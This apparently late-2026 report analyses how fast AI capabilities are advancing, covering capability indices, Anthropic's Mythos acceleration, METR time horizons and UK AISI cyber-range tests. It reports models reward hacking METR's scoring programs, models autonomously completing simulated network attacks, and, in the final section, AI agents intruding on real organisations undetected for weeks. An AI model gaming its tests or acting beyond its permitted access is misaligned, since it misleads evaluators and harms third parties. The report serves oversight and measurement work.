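Much of the delay in detecting the change of pace was the time it took to build the instruments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the index might reveal changes of pace, but no such index existed in 2024. Even with one, the evidence in July 2024 would have been weak. On today's scores, the record rose by 2.4 points between April and June 2024, after rising by 1.4 points in the previous 13 months. The rise was much faster, but the total increase since GPT-4 was about as large as the uncertainty in GPT-4's own score. Stronger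 evidence came with o1-mini in September and o1 in December, which together added more than 12 points.

The date of the break is also less certain than it looks. Including models from before 2023 moves it to the middle of 2024 and lowers the ratio to about 1.7. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's data to October 2024. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump. If capability jumped in September, the second line would have to start rising earlier to reach the new level, so perhaps little changed in April. If the shift came with the first reasoning models that autumn, METR noticed it within about six months.

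Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. It uses data back to December 2021 but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The group's more recent figure of 14 points a year since September 2024 suggests the public frontier has kept roughly the same pace since April 2024.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. After a single speed-up, each year brings as much progress as the last, but if progress is still speeding up, each year brings more. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several trend shapes on four measures of capability. On the three measures that showed an acceleration, two separate straight trends fitted best. However, Epoch AI also says in its summary of the Rosetta Stone paper that real accelerations may be more gradual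 than a method with a single break assumes.

These rates can be compared only if a point represents the same increase in capability at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Unequal steps don't affect rankings, but they can create or hide an acceleration. Suppose the record rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next, so the pace seems to double. If each point above 110 represented only half as much capability, the pace would have been constant. The benchmark scores might not show whether the points are equal, because the fitted model could account for much of the difference by changing the slopes of the harder tests.

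METR's time horizon offers some reassurance because it is measured in the hours that tasks take people, not on an abstract scale. Its growth also sped up in 2024, but by 40%, compared with 90% for the ECI. It is fairly safe to conclude that progress accelerated in 2024, but the size of the acceleration is much less certain.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calls its version of the index the AECI. It covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and tests link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with ECI scores.

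Ho and colleagues used the break date that best fit the data, but Anthropic tried three dates, one for each of the three models before Mythos. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

The earlier pace is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all the disagreement is about the later one. Only one record-setting model followed Opus 4.6, and it came just two months later, so small errors have a large effect on the later pace. Reading the scores from Anthropic's graph, Anterola and colleagues find a gain of 9 points in 61 days, or 54 points a year. Each point of error in that gain changes the annual pace by 6 points. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the pace would have been 36 points a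 year.

Mythos's score was unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got large error bars. It was more worried about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made Mythos look better or worse. Anthropic used the tests it normally tracks, but a company tends to track tests of the skills it is trying to improve.

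Anthropic also repeated the analysis for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time. This is a good check because if every new model looks like a trend break at release, another apparent break is not evidence that the pace has changed. But the company had only eight earlier frontier models, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely.

### A jump or a new pace

Anthropic later reported that Mythos was 5.8 points above a line through those eight models. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of the trend. That is evidence of a higher level of capability, but it is little help in judging whether the rate of improvement had changed. The table shows where Anthropic's best model would be six months later under each of three explanations.

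| Explanation of Mythos's score | Expected distance above the old line after six months |
|---|---|
| Chance or a favourable set of tests | About 0 points |
| A single jump, then the old pace | 5.8 points |
| A single jump, then twice the old pace | 12.6 points |

All three allow for the same score in April 2026, and only scores from later models can distinguish them. A line drawn from the break to a single new model fits that model perfectly whatever the true pace is, so there is no error to judge the fit by. Even a rough check would take at least two later models, and more if their scores were as uncertain as Mythos's. Anthropic said it did not know whether the new trend would continue.

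Nine days after announcing Mythos, the company announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about 1 point above the same line, within the margin of error. This fits a single jump caused by something particular to Mythos, such as its size. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos and set no record, so it doesn't affect the slope ratio. Its score showed that Anthropic's regular series of models had not sped up, but not how the next record-setting model would score.

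METR published more evidence in November 2026, in a report based on 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the report's finding that AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

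The lowest of Anthropic's April ratios, 1.86, was very close to the later estimate, while the highest was far too large. The lowest came from the break at Opus 4.5, which left more than twice as much time to measure the new pace as the break at Opus 4.6. It should therefore have been more reliable than an estimate from the later break, though luck may also have helped. Anyone who said in April that Anthropic's pace had doubled would have been roughly right, but without enough evidence to know it. Better evidence did not become public until 13 months after October 2025.

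Even then, METR regarded its overall estimate as very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine the question fully because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that the company would do its own analysis.

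The public ECI shows no comparable second acceleration. The unreleased models explain part of the difference. The two indices also use different benchmarks, and the ECI's frontier includes every developer. A single company can improve faster than that frontier while it is catching up.

### A common threshold at five times the trend

For a change of pace to trigger safety measures, someone has to decide how large it must be. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is two years of progress in one year. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all companies, which a model crosses if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

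The three-month figure comes from comparing how much extra progress each threshold implies. Let $r_0$ be the normal pace per year. A company that doubles its pace for a year gains $(2r_0 - r_0) \times 1 = r_0$ more than it otherwise would have. A company that goes five times as fast for $m$ months gains an extra $(5r_0 - r_0) \times m/12 = r_0 m/3$, which equals $r_0$ when $m$ is 3.

To apply the threshold, they compare a company's newest record-setting model with one at least three months older:

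$$\frac{(C_n - C_{n-k})/(t_n - t_{n-k})}{r_0} \ge 5,$$

where $C$ is a model's score, $t$ is its release date and $k$ is the number of record-setting models one has to go back. For Mythos, this means going back to Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier. Mythos scored 161, so the pace was 44 points a year. The normal pace, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16 points a year. The ratio is 2.7, well below 5. Using Opus 4.6 as the starting point and ignoring the three-month minimum would raise it to 3.3.

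The proposal has several advantages. Anyone with the scores can do the calculation, and it doesn't depend on what employees think of a model. The normal pace is measured over a fixed period. Otherwise, a company that kept speeding up could raise its own baseline and never seem to break the trend. False alarms from noise should also be very rare. Given Anthropic's normal pace, its score would have to rise about 20 points in three months to cross the threshold, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released 14 months apart.

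A rule that noise can hardly ever trigger will also miss most real accelerations. A company could go four times as fast as normal for five years, and so make 20 years of progress, without crossing the threshold. The two companies' thresholds are equivalent only in how much extra progress they represent when crossed. A company that doubled its pace for a year would meet Anthropic's condition on speed without coming near the common threshold. Anterola and colleagues intend their threshold as a minimum, and companies may be stricter, but a minimum this high would rarely constrain any company.

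The choice of baseline could also decide the result. The researchers allow either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, and the ECI's pace roughly doubled during 2024. If Anthropic's normal pace had been half as fast, the same Mythos score would have given a ratio of 5.3 and crossed the threshold. Anterola and colleagues recognise that relying on release dates is another weakness, because a company could avoid an alarm by holding a model back. They suggest outside audits in such cases. Anthropic had three unreleased models in the autumn of 2026, so a calculation based on releases would already have been months out of date.

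A rule could instead count the extra progress and raise an alarm once a company is a full year ahead of its old trend. The alarm would come after three months at five times the normal pace, six months at three times, and a year at twice. Like CUSUM, the rule would add up departures from the trend that are too small to stand out individually, but it would also accumulate any error in the baseline. If Anthropic's true normal pace were 16 points a year and the rule used 13.6, it would raise a false alarm after less than six years of steady progress.

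Mythos would have been about two-fifths of the way to such an alarm. If Anthropic had progressed at 1.9 times the old pace since October 2025, it would have been nine-tenths of the way there after a year. By then Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thought the company seemed to have already crossed its own threshold, even though the pace was less than half of what the five-times rule requires.

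## METR's time horizon and the limits of its task set

METR's time horizon measures models in hours of human work, which people can understand without knowing statistics. A gain of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index is harder to translate into what work AI can now do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart helped build support for slowing AI development. But by the middle of 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely, and its estimates for one model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

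### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It requires a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed. According to METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, report about four attempts at a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's figure instead.

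METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people $t$ minutes. A better model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how much the chance of success falls each time task length doubles. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. At 80% the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is $2^{(\alpha-1.39)/\beta}$ minutes. A model with $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 1$ has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

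The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of solving every two-hour task.

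### Seventeen times a year or under four

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. The table gives several of the new values, along with the later estimate for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
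| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of $d$ days multiplies the horizon by $2^{365/d}$ over a year, so these rates give factors of 3.6, 6.9 and about 17. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the horizon would grow in a year to 19 hours at the slowest rate, about two and a half working days, and to 92 hours at the fastest, more than two working weeks.

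Both figures come from the same analysis, so anyone can support a calm or an alarming forecast by choosing the start date. The long period includes more models but averages over years when progress was slower. The short period is more recent but includes so few models that METR gave no confidence interval for it.

The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old set, the time horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024, or grown about tenfold a year, compared with 17-fold a year on the new set. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for GPT-4 fell, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The growth in horizon between the two models therefore increased from 25-fold to 61-fold, and the doubling time fell from 6.2 months to 4.9. This comparison suggested a steady pace when GPT-5 launched, but on the new tasks it would have suggested that progress was speeding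 up.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. He had thought the horizon might reach eight hours by then, but it had not.

Nguyen and Fithian's work suggests caution about the fastest figure. They fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that, between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

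Frontier models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024. The horizon doubled about every 80 days from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, beyond the easy stretch. Each figure rests on only two models, but they suggest that the 89-day trend is partly due to the tasks. Some acceleration remains, since 113 days is still far shorter than 196.

### Too few long tasks

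The curve is most reliable where a model passes some tasks and fails others, but by early 2026 the best models were passing most of the tasks. METR had doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, but only to 31, and had timed people on five of those. Of the 228 tasks in total, five took 16 hours or longer. If a model solves three of those five, its true success rate on tasks that long could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

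Once a model succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, its 50% horizon depends on extending the curve past them. If a model passes 85% of four-hour tasks and 75% of eight-hour tasks, a curve through those two points reaches 50% at 26 hours. If it instead passes 80% of the eight-hour tasks, one more in every 20, the curve is flatter and reaches 50% at 126 hours, which is almost five times as long.

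Small statistical choices also matter more near the upper end of the task set. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a month of progress at an 89-day doubling time, so the correction hardly affects the trend, but it would have mattered more to anyone who had set a precaution to take effect at an exact number of hours.

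On 8 May METR added Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted that colleagues could create similar software tasks hard enough to measure the best agents through the end of 2026. Agents had already built imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

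METR published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November. In the full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

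The two versions appeared 196 days apart. In that time the horizon would have doubled on the slow trend and more than quadrupled on the fast one, so new results from the missing months would have helped most to tell the trends apart.

Mathematics benchmarks have also become too easy to measure further progress. By September 2026, the best score on FrontierMath was 94%, and AI had saturated Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch AI introduced in July 2025.

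### Cheating and test software

METR published a time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol between May and November. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. A model cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets a passing mark without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR searches for such attempts with keywords and language models, and people then check the suspicious ones.

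The lowest estimate would put Sol behind Mythos. The highest is 17 times Mythos's minimum, equal to a year's growth on the fast trend, although Sol appeared only about two months after Mythos. METR's estimates are much steadier for models within the task set's range. Its published figures for o3 run from 78 to 121 minutes, even though METR changed both the tasks and the test software.

No way of counting a cheating run is neutral. Marking it as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly. Marking it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, though fooling a scoring program can take skill. Leaving the run out assumes the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and cannot solve, but it probably cheats more on tasks it finds hard. METR would learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again, but this takes time, and the model may find another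 loophole.

The harness can matter as much as the scoring. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, which leaves room to measure improvement in later models, but it scored 99.9% in the harness with OpenAI's memory features, which leaves almost none.

METR's results have been less sensitive to the software around the model. When METR moved its tests from its own system to one developed by Britain's AI Security Institute, it ran three models on the new tasks in both systems. o3's time horizon was 116 minutes in the old system and 119 in the new one, and the other two models' horizons changed by about a minute each. The differences were larger on the old tasks, where GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in METR's own system.

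That comparison covers only a change in the general test system. METR also tries different agent programs on a small practice set and chooses a suitable one for each model, so one model's gain over another may come partly from a better agent program.

### Passing a test and producing usable work

The most common objection to the time horizon is that it is measured on programming tasks with clear right answers, which are a narrow part of human work. METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any eight-hour job. The people METR times know little about the project in advance, so even in software the horizon reflects how long a task would take a new hire or freelancer. An experienced member of the team might finish much sooner.

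METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, though often with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. These results support using the chart to judge how fast AI is improving, but they give little help in judging whether AI can do a particular job this year.

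Even in programming, passing an automatic test may not be enough for a change to be accepted. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their solutions as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. This is consistent with its 2025 trial, in which developers accepted fewer than 44% of AI suggestions.

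Later models have not closed this gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index.

The trend can hold even if some solutions that pass the tests aren't usable. If people would accept 70% of passing solutions, whatever the task's length, the earlier model with a 64-minute horizon would have to pass 71% of the time to produce usable work half the time. It passes that often on 34-minute tasks. If the 70% stays the same for later models, their horizons for usable work will also be about half as long as the test suggests, but will double just as often. The trend would be misleading only if the share of acceptable solutions changed, for instance because developers trained models to satisfy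 automatic tests and neglected everything else.

METR's November update included some tasks that are hard to grade automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the failures.

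### Half the time

Another objection is that nobody would employ a person who failed half the time. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If the scoring program rejects correct answers on just three of 228 tasks, even a perfect model will score below 99%. METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others when it enlarged its set, mostly because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

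METR also says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. But horizons that grow at the same rate can still be very far apart. Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If the same curve held at higher reliability, its 99% horizon would be at most about four minutes. That is a long extrapolation, especially through the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly matters, but it shows how much work a user might still have to check.

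OpenAI's records of its own research give some reason to doubt that the trends always match. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports figures that the company released in November. Between March and the autumn, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks.

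If the tasks are treated as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, fitting METR's kind of curve to each pair of figures gives a 50% horizon that rises from 51 minutes to 133, but an 80% horizon that rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on just two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, agents may have become much better at occasionally finishing long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

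The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. For Google he finds about nine minutes. He calculates that projections of METR's chart overstate OpenAI's figure 33-fold and Google's 41-fold, and that the gap is growing.

Those ratios compare the companies' records with horizons that Naam projects from scores on Epoch AI's index, not with horizons METR measured. Mythos's measured horizon of 3.1 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Naam notes that a specialist may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR hires, which could explain most of that gap. But OpenAI's agents in the autumn were probably stronger than Mythos, so a fair comparison would leave more of the gap unexplained.

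The company's records are also an imperfect measure of progress. People give AI harder work as it improves, so the success rate can stay flat even when the models get better. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could greatly affect the overall success rate, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, which is a good reason to keep METR's measure even though its tasks are less like daily work.

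### What a longer-lasting test would need

To remain useful for a year, a test must include tasks that the best models cannot yet do. If the best horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every 89 days, the set needs tasks of about 270 hours, or seven working weeks. Having four people do each of 20 such tasks would take almost 22,000 hours and cost about $3.3 million at $150 an hour, the rate METR paid developers in its 2025 trial. On the slow trend, tasks of 58 hours would be enough, and the total would be about $700,000.

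Seven weeks is also a long time to wait for a task to be timed, because on the fast trend the horizon would grow by nearly half in the meantime. Expert estimates are a reasonable substitute. If experts guess that every long task takes twice as long as it does, the measured horizon will be double the true one, and the estimated date of reaching a given horizon will be off by one doubling time, or three to six months. That error is unwelcome but much better than having no estimate. METR could then time people on a sample of the tasks to see how far off the experts were.

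The set also needs enough tasks near the limit of what models can do. Measuring a success rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points either way takes roughly 100 independent tasks, and METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Each new version should keep some old tasks and retest some old models, so that the effect of changing the tasks isn't mistaken for faster or slower progress. METR could re-estimate the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models for the January version, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Developers could help by keeping retired models available to testers.

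Results also have to arrive quickly. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and Mythos appeared on its chart a month after Anthropic announced it. In August 2026 the chart still had no values for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Checking for cheating causes some of the delay, so testers should decide before each evaluation how to count it, and also publish the results under the other ways of counting. They could also publish scores from two harnesses, as ARC Prize does.

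Automatic scores can give the first warning, but people who would have to use the work should judge a sample of it. METR could ask them to record how long they need to make each solution acceptable. If a new model passes no more tests than the last one, but its solutions take an hour to fix instead of a day, it has improved in a way that the current chart would not show.

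## Government cyber tests and incidents discovered late

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, measures time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software work, and it has the same shortage of long tasks. It also tests models on simulated company networks, where in 2026 they repeatedly did better than it had forecast. That same year, AI systems under test intruded on real organisations, and sometimes nobody outside the developer found out for months.

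### A doubling time that kept shrinking

AISI tests models on security puzzles in isolated set-ups and estimates each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate. More than a third of the task times come from timed attempts by experts, and the rest are expert estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls this an acceleration, but the pace probably didn't change that much in three months. If both estimates started with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the first would imply 1.75 doublings by November 2025 and the second 3.6 by February 2026, so the horizon would have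 had to double almost twice in those three months. More likely, the two estimates also differ in the models or tasks they cover.

The February figure is fairly solid. Leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI gets 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Extending the faster trend from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gives about 40 minutes for April 2026. Mythos completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how far above the trend the two models were. It also could not tell whether they were a single jump or the start of a faster pace, the same problem Anthropic had with its own index.

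The public learned of the eight-month estimate in December 2025 from *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release by DSIT, the government's technology department. AISI did not publish its February estimate until May, when two models had already exceeded the trend it described. From February to May, an outsider's year-ahead projection based on the eight-month estimate would have been too low by a factor of two. Officials may have seen the new estimate sooner, since AISI produces these estimates partly to help governments prepare.

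### From half a simulated attack to a hardened network

A puzzle tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires many steps in a row. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over without help. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In December 2026 AISI reported results from a much harder range, Zero Energy.

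| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average, never finished | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 runs | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | Never finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | | Finished all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | Finished 12 of 12 |

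Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, but looking only at whether a model finished exaggerates how much better it was than Opus 4.6. If all the steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average would correspond to a success rate of about 95% per step, and Mythos's to about 98%. AISI counts completed steps, so anyone with its data could see that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack.

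The gap between the two versions of Mythos, 3 out of ten against 6, is weak evidence that one is stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in more than a third of such comparisons. But the later version also finished a second range that the earlier one could not, so it probably was stronger. A test of one version can therefore be out of date before the developer announces a new model.

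AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps. The network has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, but they were still too low.

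The five hours in that headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is enough to conclude that its true success rate on this range is at least about 74%.

Irregular, another outside evaluator, found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but a less abrupt one than the older model's complete failure and the newer model's complete success suggest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, so the test can still detect the next shift in capability.

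On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, after a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. In the policy wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce, one way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests something very close to this. AISI published its result 116 days after OpenAI's warning and about three months after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI saw the shift first because it had the model first, and outsiders could not confirm the shift on this range until someone had built it.

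### What an outside tester adds

A developer's warning about its own model is hard to interpret because it may also serve as advertising. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), when Anthropic described Mythos as a danger to the world's software, sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was about as good on several security benchmarks and had caused no such alarm. AISI had tested the two models on the same cyber range. Its results support both Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a step up from earlier models and the sceptics' claim that a competitor had nearly caught up.

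The institute had studied more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, so it can compare a new model with predecessors from several companies. It can also work with other governments. In July 2026, it and its American counterpart, CAISI, published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

But the targets are simulations. Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security team, cloud services or real users, and its software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also switched off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The Last Ones doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably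 break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Anterola and colleagues consider The Last Ones the best public stand-in for this kind of capability, but they do not treat its success rate as the success rate of real attacks. In their model, an attack succeeds only if every phase does:

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n,$$

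where each $p$ is the chance of getting through one phase after succeeding at all the earlier ones. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting into a network, a 90% chance of taking it over once inside, and a 10% chance of finishing before the defenders stop it. It then succeeds in 2.7% of attacks. AISI's ranges mostly measure the middle number. The other two may be low enough to protect any particular company, but an attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts would still expect several successes.

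Limiting a model's computing budget can also hide its capability. On the puzzles, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. On The Last Ones it allows 100 million, and the models were still improving when they reached that limit. AISI must choose between a low limit that makes models comparable over time and a high one that shows what they can do. ARC Prize faces a similar choice with its two harnesses.

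AISI also depends on developers for early access and for versions with the safeguards switched off. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the model's release, and published the results on 1 December. Four days were enough for a dozen parallel runs, but would not be enough to test a model that needed several weeks to carry out an attack.

### How long the incidents of 2026 took to surface

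Pre-release tests measure what a model can do when asked, but developers also have to notice what their systems do unprompted. The incidents of 2026 show how quickly they noticed. The table gives lags as ranges where only the month is known.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others were told | Lag until the developer knew | Lag until others were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
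| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 7–9 days | 3–5 days |
| Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September (government) | 44–74 days | 84 days |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Up to 120 days | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Google's test breach | May | By September | September | Up to 152 days | 93–152 days |

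Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced the break-in four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. The announcement probably helped OpenAI, because searching records for a known target and date is much easier than searching for anything unusual. The shortest lag in the table may therefore be due more to Hugging Face's monitoring than to OpenAI's.

In the Medicare case, the developer took 44 to 74 days to discover the incident and another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. Discovery took more than half of the total time, even if the developer knew on August 1.

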